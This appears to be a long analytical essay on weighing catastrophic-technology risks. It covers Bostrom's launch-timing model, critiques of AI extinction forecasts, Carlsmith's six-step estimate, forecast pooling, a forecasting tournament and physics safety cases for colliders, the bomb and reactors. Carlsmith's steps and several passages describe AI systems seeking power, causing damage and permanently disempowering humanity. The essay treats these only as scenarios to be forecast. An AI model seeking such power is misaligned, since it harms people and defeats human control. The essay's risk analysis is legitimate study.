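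In the model, the worst outcome is also death, which has a value of zero. Bostrom says in one passage that the tolerable probability of misaligned superintelligence is "plausibly as high as 100%", because a misaligned system might not kill everyone. Several readers found this far from reassuring, since the survivors could end up in permanent servitude to the AI or the few people who controlled it. If a failed launch were as bad as 1,400 good years are good, the now-or-never threshold would be 49% instead of 97%. Bostrom's paper does not include outcomes worse than death, so it doesn't help someone whose main fear is a bad life under AI.

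### Is a stated premise a rationalisation?

Habryka is right that the premise greatly affects the conclusion. Giving future generations a modest weight instead of none lengthens the best wait from 9 years to 17 or 39. But the rest of the paper still adds to what the premise tells us. Even with future generations left out, the best date ranges from today to many decades away, depending on the starting risk, the pace of research and the discount rate. Few people who accepted the premise could have guessed that a middling pace of research justifies the longest wait, or that an optimist and a pessimist should launch at the same level of risk.

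A model's result can depend mostly on one input without being a rationalisation, and Bostrom's record counts against the charge. He spent two decades publishing on the premise that favours caution, noted in 2003 that the other premise would favour speed, and named that premise in the title of the paper that uses it. A reader who rejects it can discard the model's dates and keep its formulas, as the reader who reran the model did.

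The presentation is harder to defend. Haggstrom calls the sentence that sets the impersonal view aside a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom disown the advice while others act on it. He also holds Bostrom responsible for publishing this analysis first and leaving the impersonal one for later. The complaint has some force because the conclusions state, without any condition, that superintelligence should be compared to surgery and not Russian roulette. That is true only if nothing but the patient's own survival is at stake. Bostrom says that the companion analysis "might never get done", and without it a policymaker who reads only this paper will see half of the comparison. These are reasons to read the conclusion as dependent on its premise, but they do not show that Bostrom picked the premise to get the conclusion.

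An unstated value judgement can mislead readers more than a stated one. Bostrom's omission of future generations is easy to see, and readers argued about it at length below the online post. But readers must do some algebra to discover that a threshold of 0.001% depends on valuing a year of life at 47,000 years of consumption, and those who liked the cautious conclusion would have little reason to check.

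## Where the probabilities come from

A threshold can guide a decision only if there is a probability to compare with it, and the available probabilities for AI differ enormously. Twelve people who reviewed the same six-step argument for an AI catastrophe by 2070 gave overall estimates from about one in five million to more than three in four. A modeller free to pick any figure in that range could get either answer at nearly every threshold discussed so far.

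### The case against using the numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor ask how a forecaster could convince a sceptic that an estimate is right. The forecaster could point to past cases, derive the estimate from a theory, or ask the sceptic to trust a skilled person's judgement. They argue that none of these works for estimates of AI extinction risk.

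An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, called a reference class. Choosing the class always takes some judgement, but for car accidents a different choice might change the estimate by only 20% or so. The choice is harder for political events. When analysts were estimating the chance that Greece would leave the euro, no country had ever done so, but they could compare a Greek exit with failed negotiations or withdrawals from treaties. For AI extinction, people have proposed the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone can build superintelligent AI or whether people would lose control of it.

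A good theory can make up for a lack of cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that ended a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. They can then use physics to estimate roughly how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. The nearest equivalent for AI is a set of estimates of how much computing power a human-level system would need, which assume it would need about as much as a brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider these estimates far shakier than the asteroid calculation, and the estimates have no bearing on loss of control.

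That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, which is hard to check against a track record. A record of calling elections correctly would not make someone credible about an alien landing, and nobody will ever score a forecast of extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show that a good record can also hide large errors about small risks. Two forecasters know the true probability of every event they are asked about. One always reports it, while the other never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two differ on only one question in a hundred, and by at most one percentage point. Under one common scoring rule, it would take about 100 million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster had the better score, and under another it would take about a trillion. A forecaster could therefore have an excellent record while reporting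 one-in-a-million risks as 1% risks.

The size of those numbers depends on the even spread. Suppose instead that a forecaster gives 300 unrelated events a 1% chance each and none of them happens. If 1% was right, the chance of that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so a few hundred questions about rare events would be enough to raise suspicion that 1% was too high. Skill at estimating small probabilities can therefore be measured in principle, but nobody has a few hundred past events that resemble AI extinction, so estimates of that risk can't be tested this way.

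Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI could change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. One popular scoring rule imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens, which gives forecasters a reason to report the high end of a range. Narayanan and Kapoor say they leave aside reasons the estimates might be too low, because those who want to restrict people's freedom should carry the burden of proof.

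Their conclusion about policy depends on this principle about freedom as well as on their criticism of forecasting. In a liberal democracy, they argue, the state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A ban on releasing AI models openly, for example, would require particular companies and users to make a sacrifice because of a speculative risk. They don't object to companies or academics using such forecasts, but they want governments to choose policies that suit a range of estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible.

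### Uncertainty in both directions

Defenders of forecasting grant that estimates of AI risk are rough, but deny that officials reason better without them. An official who calls a risk "remote" still has some probability in mind, and readers will disagree about what the word means. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. That is a forecast about the same unprecedented event without a number, although they promise to defend it in a later essay.

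Numbers also show when people change their minds. Forecasters on the website Metaculus put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine at 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, 13 days before the invasion. This example has limited force against Narayanan and Kapoor, because they accept forecasting for geopolitics. But the same method could apply to events that could lead to an AI catastrophe. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a million and someone who puts it at 10% can each say in advance how likely they think an AI-enabled attack on a power grid is, and how much such an attack would change their estimate of the risk. If the attack happened, anyone who had thought it nearly impossible would have to account for that forecast.

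Several readers of the essay objected that unreliable estimates don't support inaction either. If we can't tell how large the risk is, we can't know that it is small enough to ignore. One reader borrowed an example in which we learn from a very reliable source that aliens will arrive in 20 years, but learn nothing about what they want. We would have no reference class or theory for estimating the risk, yet hardly anyone would advise governments to wait and see.

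Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that the burden of proof is not symmetrical. But their principle is about coercion, so it counts against banning open models and much less against paying for safety research. Continuing development also exposes people to a danger they never agreed to, which was Haggstrom's complaint about launching without consent. A principle that protects people from risks and restrictions they could reasonably reject does not automatically favour leaving developers alone.

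Another reader raised a problem that would remain even if forecasters were perfectly accurate. For an asteroid, it is clear what "the risk if nobody acts" means. AI has no clear baseline of this kind, because developers try to make their products controllable for commercial reasons anyway. A person's p(doom) therefore includes a guess about what companies and governments will do, whereas a decision model needs the probability of catastrophe given each action in the table. Someone whose p(doom) is 5% because they expect governments to step in cannot enter 5% in the row for launching without any intervention.

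### An estimate in six steps

Forecasters can at least show how they reached an estimate. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) breaks the danger into six steps. Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the funder Open Philanthropy, considered AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power would help those plans succeed. Each probability in the table assumes that the earlier steps have happened. The last column gives the combined answers of a group of superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, who reviewed the argument in 2023.

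| Step | Carlsmith | Running product | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems by 2070 | 65% | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look worth deploying | 40% | 21% | 58% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 25% |
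| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% |

Carlsmith rounded the product to 5%. He would have added a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't involve every step, such as one caused by a system that nobody had much incentive to build. In May 2022 he raised the overall estimate to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the steps.

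He did not ask anyone to rely on the exact number. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind, and low and high guesses for the steps gave totals from about 1% to 40%. Judged as a precise estimate, a figure like 5.1% would be indefensible. He gave numbers because readers would have learned less about his view from phrases like "significant risk" and would have found it harder to disagree with him productively.

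The breakdown does help show where people disagree. The superforecasters gave the whole argument about a 1% chance, a fifth of Carlsmith's original figure, but they were more pessimistic than he was about the first three steps. They thought it more likely that someone would build dangerous systems, and much less likely that those systems would do enormous damage and take over. Arguing about how fast AI is advancing would barely narrow the gap, because even if the superforecasters became certain that such systems were coming by 2070, their estimate would rise only from 1% to about 1.25%.

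Carlsmith later proposed a check on such numbers that needs no reference class. If someone's probability of catastrophe is 1%, they should think there is at most a 50% chance that it will ever reach 2%, and at most a 10% chance that it will ever reach 10%. Otherwise they already expect to be more worried on average, and should be more worried now. A person who says 0.1% but expects the next few generations of AI to frighten them is inconsistent. Carlsmith wrote that new models had surprised him at a gut level even when he had predicted them, and that he had come to trust his gut scepticism less. In November 2025, on joining the AI company Anthropic, he described himself in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* as substantially more worried about misaligned AI than is typical there.

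### Do long chains make estimates too low?

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump at most a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. According to Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, Silver divided the campaign into six stages and gave Trump no better than even odds at each. Even odds at all six multiply to 1.6%. By late March, Trump had passed four stages. Even odds at the last two would have given him a 25% chance, but prediction markets implied 75%.

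Yudkowsky argues in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* that the forecast went wrong because the probability for each stage should have assumed that all the earlier ones had happened. A candidate who has won four stages is probably much stronger than the forecaster first believed, so the chance of winning the fifth should be well above the original guess. Even forecasters who know this find it hard to revise their beliefs far enough when the earlier wins are only imaginary. The error Yudkowsky describes is real, although one nomination does not prove that 2% was too low, since unlikely things sometimes happen.

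Small errors in the same direction compound over a long chain. If the correct probability at each of six steps is 80% and a cautious forecaster says 70%, the result is 12% instead of 26%. Whether this understates or overstates the risk depends on whether the chain ends in catastrophe or survival. A forecaster who listed six things that all had to go right for humanity to survive, and gave each an 80% chance, would put survival at 26% and catastrophe at 74%.

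Eli Lifland makes a similar complaint in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Carlsmith's steps concern avoiding a catastrophe, whereas Lifland would start from what it takes to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. He thinks Carlsmith's framing may have biased Carlsmith and his readers towards low numbers. Lifland put the probability of catastrophe at 30%. Nate Soares, who also thought that survival, rather than catastrophe, needed many things to go right, put it above 77%.

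Carlsmith anticipated some of this. He rewrote the argument with three steps instead of six and again got about 5%, then rephrased both versions in terms of things going well and got a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. He admitted that this was weak evidence, because by then he was used to his original answer. He also pointed out that a single direct guess has the opposite fault, since it can hide how many separate things have to happen. Multiplying is correct if the conditional probabilities are correct. The best protection is probably to build the chain in both directions and distrust any estimate that changes a lot when the question is reversed.

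### How pooling changes the answer

A government with conflicting estimates has to combine them. Suppose three advisers put the danger of a technology at 1%, 10% and 60%. The table shows three ways to combine their estimates and the resulting advice for the government that can launch, wait, or give up 1 point to learn the truth first. That government should launch immediately only if the danger is below about 17%.

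| Method | Combined danger | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 24% | Learn first |
| Median (the middle answer) | 10% | Launch |
| Geometric mean of odds | 11% | Launch |

To calculate the geometric mean of odds, one converts each probability into odds (1 to 99, 1 to 9 and 3 to 2), multiplies the odds, takes the cube root and converts the result back into a probability. An answer of 0.01% greatly lowers the geometric mean but hardly affects an ordinary average.

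The twelve reviews of Carlsmith's argument show how much the method of combining estimates can matter. The mean of their overall estimates is about 17%, the median is 2.8% and the geometric mean of odds is 1.3%. (These figures treat "more than 77%" and "less than 0.001%" as 77% and 0.001%.) Leaving out the lowest estimate, Thorstad's, raises the geometric mean figure to 3.4%. Someone who wanted to report a high or a low consensus could do so honestly from the same twelve answers.

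When a catastrophe depends on several steps, averaging experts' estimates for each step can produce an overall risk that none of them believes. Suppose there are two steps, and one expert gives them probabilities of 10% and 90%, while another gives them 90% and 10%. Both experts think the overall risk is 9%, but if an analyst averages their estimates for each step first, both steps come to 50% and the overall risk to 25%.

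*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in an essay contest on AI forecasts, is based on a survey of 42 people interested in AI risk, who answered a version of Carlsmith's questions that assumed someone had built highly capable AI. Their average direct estimate of the chance of catastrophe from out-of-control AI was 23.2%. Multiplying their average answers to the separate steps gave 18.7%. The author then ran 5,000 simulations, each of which picked one person's answer at random for each step and multiplied the answers together. About half of the simulated risks were below 3%, and about one in twenty were 50% or more. The essay's headline estimate was 1.6%.

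The two-expert example shows why most of the simulated risks can be so low. Mixing the experts' answers gives four equally likely combinations, with risks of 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Three of the four are below 10% because one low answer makes the product small even if the other answer is high. But the ordinary average of the four is 25%, the same figure the analyst got by averaging the answers to each step before multiplying.

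The low headline figure therefore depends on how the author averaged the simulated risks. A critic who worked at the foundation behind the prize pointed out that 1.6% was the geometric mean of the odds, while the ordinary average of the risks was 9.65%. The 18.7% was higher still because the author had also used odds to average the answers to each step, and many of those answers were close to 100%. The ordinary average is the right one for choosing an action. Suppose the government in the example above thinks the danger is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. Its overall chance of disaster is 25%, so learning first scores 8 and launching scores 7.5. If it used the geometric mean of odds, it would put the danger at 9% and launch, lowering its expected score by half a point.

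The author replied that the spread of risks mattered more than any single summary. There are also respectable arguments for using odds to combine different people's forecasts, as opposed to one person's uncertainty. If one forecaster says 1% and another says 99%, averaging their odds gives 50%, as it should. The survey answers fall between the two cases, so neither side is clearly right. But it would be a mistake to read 1.6% as a fair betting price.

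The spread is also questionable, because each simulated "world" combines different people's opinions. The essay recommends finding out whether we live in a low-risk or a high-risk world, which is good advice if such worlds exist. The method also assumes that someone's answer to one step tells us nothing about their answers to the others, and the author calls it very fragile when this is false. If one expert gave 90% for both steps and another gave 10% for both, their overall estimates would be 81% and 1%, which average 41%, but mixing their answers would lower the average to 25%. People who think AI will be hard to align may well also think it will be hard to stop, in which case the mixing lowers the estimated risk for no good reason.

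### The forecasting tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tried to produce better estimates by having people debate their forecasts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, it ran from June to October 2022 and brought together superforecasters and experts in fields relevant to existential risk. The 80 superforecasters and 89 experts worked through four stages of forecasting and discussion, with rewards for accuracy and for explanations that helped others forecast better. Because no one could be rewarded after an extinction for having predicted it, the organisers rewarded people on the distant questions for predicting one another's answers. The table shows the estimates of the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100.

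| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

Few people changed their minds, even though the organisers paid them for persuading others. The median expert still thought extinction about eight times as likely as the median superforecaster did. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, Scott Alexander treats the result as a challenge to his own earlier estimate of a 33% chance of extinction from AI. He found the numbers reassuring, since this kind of exercise seems trustworthy, but thought it strange that two well-informed groups remained so far apart.

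Narayanan and Kapoor regard the tournament as the best exercise of its kind and use it as evidence for their view. In the forecasters' written explanations, they found speculation about how AI might behave and no quantitative models of catastrophe. If they had to trust one group, they would choose the superforecasters, because past research found that people trained in forecasting do better than subject experts.

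By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were about equally accurate, which removes the main reason for preferring the superforecasters. Both groups did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably.

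Both groups underestimated AI. The table shows the probability each gave to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

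The test scores suggest that the tournament's superforecasters were wrong about how soon AI would become capable, but not necessarily about the risk of extinction. Both groups overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so the misses do not show a general habit of expecting too little change. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's argument thought powerful AI was likely but still gave a low total probability because they expected people to contain it, and the test scores provide much less evidence about whether people will lose control of AI.

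The Forecasting Research Institute also found correlations close to zero between people's accuracy so far and their views about long-term risks. This is what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, and it means a government has no good way to pick the right adviser by track record. The next large batch of questions comes due in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have confirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%, so a "yes" would count heavily against both groups' accuracy.

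In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute introduced the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which repeatedly collects experts' predictions about AI. Narayanan advises the project and considers it extremely valuable, which is consistent with the essay. Questions about benchmarks or the labour market can be answered within a few years, so a panel can build a track record on them. He and Kapoor are less impressed by surveys that ask many researchers for a probability of extinction and publish the average, because the respondents may share the same biases and have no better evidence than anyone else.

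### Knowing only which side of the threshold

A defender of decision models can accept most of this and reply that nobody needs an exact probability, because a government only needs to know whether the risk is above or below the threshold at which its decision changes. *'Dissolving' AI Risk* makes a similar argument about spending: it hardly matters whether the risk is 1%, 10% or 100% while there are cheap and effective precautions that nobody has paid for.

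To test this reply, the table compares three estimates with thresholds from the models already described. The comparison is generous to the estimates, because a threshold concerns the risk of a particular action, while the estimates cover different events and dates and include guesses about how people will respond.

| Threshold | 0.38% (superforecasters) | 3% (AI experts) | 10% (Carlsmith, 2022) |
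|---|---|---|---|
| 97%: launch now or never (Bostrom) | go ahead | go ahead | go ahead |
| 19%: launch now or later, with research removing 10% of the risk a year (Bostrom) | go ahead | go ahead | go ahead |
| 5%: 10% growth, γ = 2 (Jones) | go ahead | go ahead | refuse |
| 0.28%: 30% growth, θ = 1.5 (Growiec and Prettner) | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| 0.001%: 30% growth, θ = 2 (Growiec and Prettner) | refuse | refuse | refuse |

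The reply works in four of the five rows, where a 26-fold disagreement about p(doom) doesn't change the advice. But the advice in the top two rows is the opposite of the advice in the bottom two, so a government that doesn't know which row it is in has to settle a dispute about values instead of one about probabilities. The cautious rows are also the least secure. With a more realistic value of life, Growiec and Prettner's thresholds rise to 16% and 8%. At 8% the advice again depends on whose estimate the government believes, and someone who shared Lifland's 30% estimate would also refuse at thresholds of 16% and 19%.

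The claim about cheap precautions also has a limit. In Jones's baseline, which counts only people alive today, safety spending becomes worthwhile once the risk over ten years exceeds about 0.33%. Spread evenly over the decades to 2100, the experts' 3% is about 0.4% a decade, just above that threshold, while the superforecasters' 0.38% is about 0.05%, well below it. A government using this baseline would therefore spend on safety if it believed the experts, but not if it believed the superforecasters.

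## When the calculation itself may be wrong

If a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, a careful reader may still conclude that the risk is closer to one in a million. The reported figure holds only if the argument behind it is sound, and the chance that even a very good argument contains a serious mistake is much higher than one in a billion. This problem is worst for the calculations that look most scientific, since nobody expects that kind of accuracy from a rough forecast of AI extinction. Physicists and engineers have produced such figures for colliders, nuclear weapons, reactors and the Space Shuttle, and there is now enough history to judge how people used them.

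### The chance that the argument fails

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, put the problem in one formula. Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where the vertical bar means "given that". A safety report supplies only P(X | A), the chance of catastrophe if its own argument holds.

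Suppose that figure is one in a billion. The argument looks solid, with only a one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw, and even if it is flawed the catastrophe remains unlikely, again at one in a thousand. The two parts of the sum are:

- Argument sound: 10⁻⁹ × 0.999, or about one in a billion
- Argument flawed: 10⁻³ × 10⁻³, or one in a million

The total is just over one in a million, and nearly all of it comes from the second line. If the scientists refined their calculation of the first line and got one in a trillion, the total would still be one in a million. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who assessed the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), spoke at an Oxford conference of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Probabilities that low can only be ones that assume the physics is right.

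A one in a thousand chance of a flaw is not an especially pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite a study which found that journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000 biomedical papers. It estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Retractions also miss the mistakes that nobody notices. However, a safety report on a famous experiment gets more scrutiny than an average medical paper, and many mistakes do not change the conclusion.

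A calculation can be wrong because of a slip in the arithmetic. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one team's software used imperial units and another's expected metric ones. The model can also leave something out. At the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954, the designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had ignored the behaviour of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. Fallout from the test killed a Japanese fisherman. Sometimes the theory is wrong, as when Lord Kelvin put the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years before anyone knew that radioactivity heats it from within.

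One objection is that a flaw could just as easily mean the risk is lower. An example in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the blogger titotal, seems to support this. Researchers fitted a curve to the death tolls of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks. Extending the curve to the whole human race gives a 3 in a billion chance that terrorism causes extinction within 50 years. But the data cover three orders of magnitude and the extension adds seven more, so a slight downward bend in the curve would make the answer a thousand times lower.

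Suppose, though, that the true figure is equally likely to be a thousand times lower or a thousand times higher. The average of the two is 1.5 in a million, 500 times the original estimate. A figure already close to zero can fall only slightly, so doubt about it nearly always raises the overall risk.

One objection is that the argument proves too much, since nobody can show with certainty that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that with no plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two possibilities cancel out. They also apply the formula to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and readers should take safety reports at face value, the example's estimate of one in a billion rises to about one in ten million.

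The weak point is P(X | not A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what value to give it. An opponent of an experiment can choose one in a thousand and a supporter one in a billion, with no data to support either figure. The value chosen can change the decision. In Posner's cost-benefit calculation for the Brookhaven collider, using the CERN team's bound on the risk gives a net benefit of about $390 million. An extra risk of one in a million over a ten-year run costs about $500 million in the same calculation, which would turn that benefit into a net loss of about $110 million.

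Very strict thresholds run into the same difficulty. Growiec and Prettner's strictest model allows a 0.001% risk of extinction. An analyst who thinks a flawed safety argument would leave a 1% risk could approve the technology only if the argument were at least 99.9% certain to be sound. Few arguments about a new technology are that reliable. With a threshold of 19%, like the one in Bostrom's model, the same doubt would hardly affect the decision.

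### Colliders

People feared that Brookhaven's Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), the machine in Posner's example, could set off a chain reaction starting from a "strangelet", a tiny, negatively charged clump of strange matter. In 1999 the physicist Frank Wilczek wrote in *Scientific American* that this was "not plausible", which set off a wave of press inquiries. According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), Brookhaven's director then asked four physicists, including Wilczek, for a report. Any delay could have helped CERN, Brookhaven's European rival, and the panel found no reason for one.

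The panel had theoretical reasons to think that dangerous strangelets do not exist. The revised version of its paper, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, described the disaster mechanisms as "firmly excluded". The panel also argued from observation that the Moon has survived 4.5 billion years of cosmic ray strikes, some at higher energies than any collider can reach. A team at CERN made a similar argument from the rate at which stars explode. Such arguments put an upper bound on the risk, but the true risk may well be zero.

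In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the Cambridge physicist Kent (2003) asked whether these bounds alone were small enough to reassure anyone. Kent multiplied each bound by a world population of 6 billion.

| Upper bound on the risk over ten years | Expected deaths if the risk is at the bound |
|---|---|
| Brookhaven, weakest assumptions: 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| CERN, main result: 1 in 50 million | 120 |
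| Brookhaven, strongest assumptions: 1 in 50 billion | about 0.1 |

Kent argued that no government would have approved RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people, and that a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad if the expected number of deaths is the same. The leader of the CERN team called multiplying the probability by the population "absurd". His team had described its bound on the risk as "safe and stringent" and said that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years. If the risk were as high as the bound allowed, a machine that ran for that long would be more likely than not to destroy the Earth.

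The Brookhaven panel made a similar mistake. In the first version of its report, it wrote that a bound of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". Kent guesses that the panel was thinking of the case in which a disaster at RHIC was nearly certain. Cosmic rays would then already have made at least 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, which would have had almost no chance of surviving. The Moon's survival therefore rules out near-certainty. But if the chance of disaster were 1 in 10,000, the expected number of dangerous strangelets on the Moon would be one, and the Moon would have had a 37% chance of surviving by luck.

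After Kent's criticism, the panel removed the reassuring phrases and declined to decide what risk was acceptable. It now based its argument on theory. But the government had partly relied on the first version when it authorised the experiments, and as far as Kent knew, Brookhaven never sought fresh approval based on the revised version. In April 2003 the laboratory's website still directed readers to the original.

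Kent derived a limit for extinction risk from British rules on nuclear waste, which accepted at most a one in a million chance a year of an accident that might kill about five people. Scaling this to the world's population gave a limit of about 10⁻¹⁵ a year, and counting future generations lowered it to 10⁻²². Some officials at CERN and Brookhaven had discussed a much looser "asteroid test", which would accept an artificial risk below the natural risk of extinction from an asteroid, about 10⁻⁹ a year. Kent did not see why a natural risk should justify an artificial one that people can easily avoid.

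These limits leave out the benefits of the research, as Kent partly concedes. They are also too strict for any argument to show that an experiment meets them. If a safety case has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, meeting a limit of 10⁻¹⁵ would require the chance of disaster, if the case is flawed, to be below one in a trillion, and nobody could defend that number. Kent's better proposal is that governments should agree on an acceptable risk before anyone proposes a particular experiment, and should involve experts who have no stake in it. In a companion paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent also suggested giving one team the job of finding flaws in the safety case.

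The safety arguments did turn out to have flaws. In 2005 Max Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is poor evidence of safety, because nobody on a destroyed planet is left to notice. RHIC had by then run for five years on an argument that ignored this. They corrected it using the Earth's fairly late formation, since if such disasters were common, most surviving observers would live on older planets. Their bound came out below 10⁻¹² a year, tighter than CERN's, so the correction did not reveal a larger risk. Kent's paper also contained an error, giving the weakest Brookhaven bound as 1 in 50,000 over the ten years, double the correct figure. The mistake stood until 2015.

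By the time CERN was preparing the LHC, the concern had shifted to black holes. Wilczek had argued in 1999 that accelerators could not make them, but advances in string theory undermined that assumption. Johnson (2009) writes in *The Black Hole Case*, a legal history of the dispute, that CERN's 2003 safety case relied instead on black holes evaporating immediately, an effect nobody had observed.

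In 2008 Mangano and the physicist Steven Giddings added two arguments. If black holes did not evaporate, they should also be unable to shed their electric charge, and cosmic rays would long ago have made charged ones that stopped inside the Earth without destroying it. If black holes could somehow lose their charge without evaporating, any that could swallow the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) brought this work into CERN's official assessment. It also tested the safety case for the LHC against measurements from RHIC, a smaller collider, which suggested that strangelets were unlikely.

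Layered arguments like these are the best answer to the formula. If each of three arguments had a 1 in 100 chance of failing, and they failed independently, the chance of all three failing would be 1 in a million. In practice they share some physics, so the gain is smaller. Ord and colleagues praised the layering but still thought the report should not settle the matter. They supposed that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths and that the whole case had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. The chance of disaster if the case were flawed would then have to be below 0.15%, and nobody had argued that it was.

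The risk estimates for RHIC served mainly to reassure people, and they gave a misleading impression of how much the Moon's survival could prove, although the conclusion that the collider was safe was probably right. The safety case for the LHC was better because critics had forced physicists to consider what would happen if the theory they favoured were wrong.

### Igniting the atmosphere

In 1942 physicists working towards the atomic bomb wondered whether an explosion could set off a fusion reaction that spread through the air. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others concluded that the hot air would lose more energy than the reaction would release. The usually cited analysis, by Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller, dates from 1946, the year after the first test.

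Kent finds the reasoning in Konopinski and colleagues' report convincing. They judged it unreasonable to expect nitrogen fusion to sustain itself, and thought a reaction that consumed the whole atmosphere even less likely. But they acknowledged a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in a more complicated way than they had allowed for. They gave no probability of catastrophe, and wrote that further work was highly desirable because their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

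In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Arthur Compton, a senior figure in the project. She reported that he would have stopped the bomb if the chance of catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculations had come out slightly lower. Kent could not see how anyone could have calculated this, so he asked Bethe in 2000. Bethe thought that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large.

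The calculation therefore guided the decision, and the number played no part in it. The calculation persuaded Bethe because it gave a physical reason why the reaction would die out, with a margin that other physicists could check. It could still have been wrong. People at the same laboratory also understood the theory behind Castle Bravo very well, yet they misjudged its yield by a factor of two or more. An error of that size would be serious only if the argument's margin were narrow.

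Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* argues that people who warn of AI catastrophes should investigate as rigorously as the bomb's designers did in 1942, because the severity of an outcome is little evidence of its probability. This is fair, but the claim that a new technology has almost no chance of causing a disaster is also extraordinary and needs the same rigour. Bethe's colleagues had to show that the atmosphere was safe, and they could do so because they had a theory of how nuclei react.

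### Reactors

Engineers can check some of their numbers, because valves and pumps fail often enough to count. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, the first full attempt to estimate the chance of a serious accident at a nuclear power plant. A team led by Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, drew two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with a mishap, such as a broken pipe, and branches according to whether each safety system works. A fault tree starts with a system's failure and traces it back to the part failures and human errors that could cause it.

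The team multiplied the probabilities along the branches and estimated the chance of a melted core at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Most meltdowns would kill few people or none. In the executive summary, the team estimated that 100 reactors together were as likely as meteorites to kill 1,000 people or more, a chance of about one in a million a year.

Multiplying failure probabilities is only valid if the failures are independent. Suppose a plant has two backup pumps, and each fails 1 time in 100 when needed. If the failures are unrelated, both pumps will fail 1 time in 10,000. But if a tenth of each pump's failures have a cause that disables both, such as a flood, they will fail together about 1 time in 900. A fault tree that leaves out these shared causes would understate the chance of losing both pumps by a factor of about 11.

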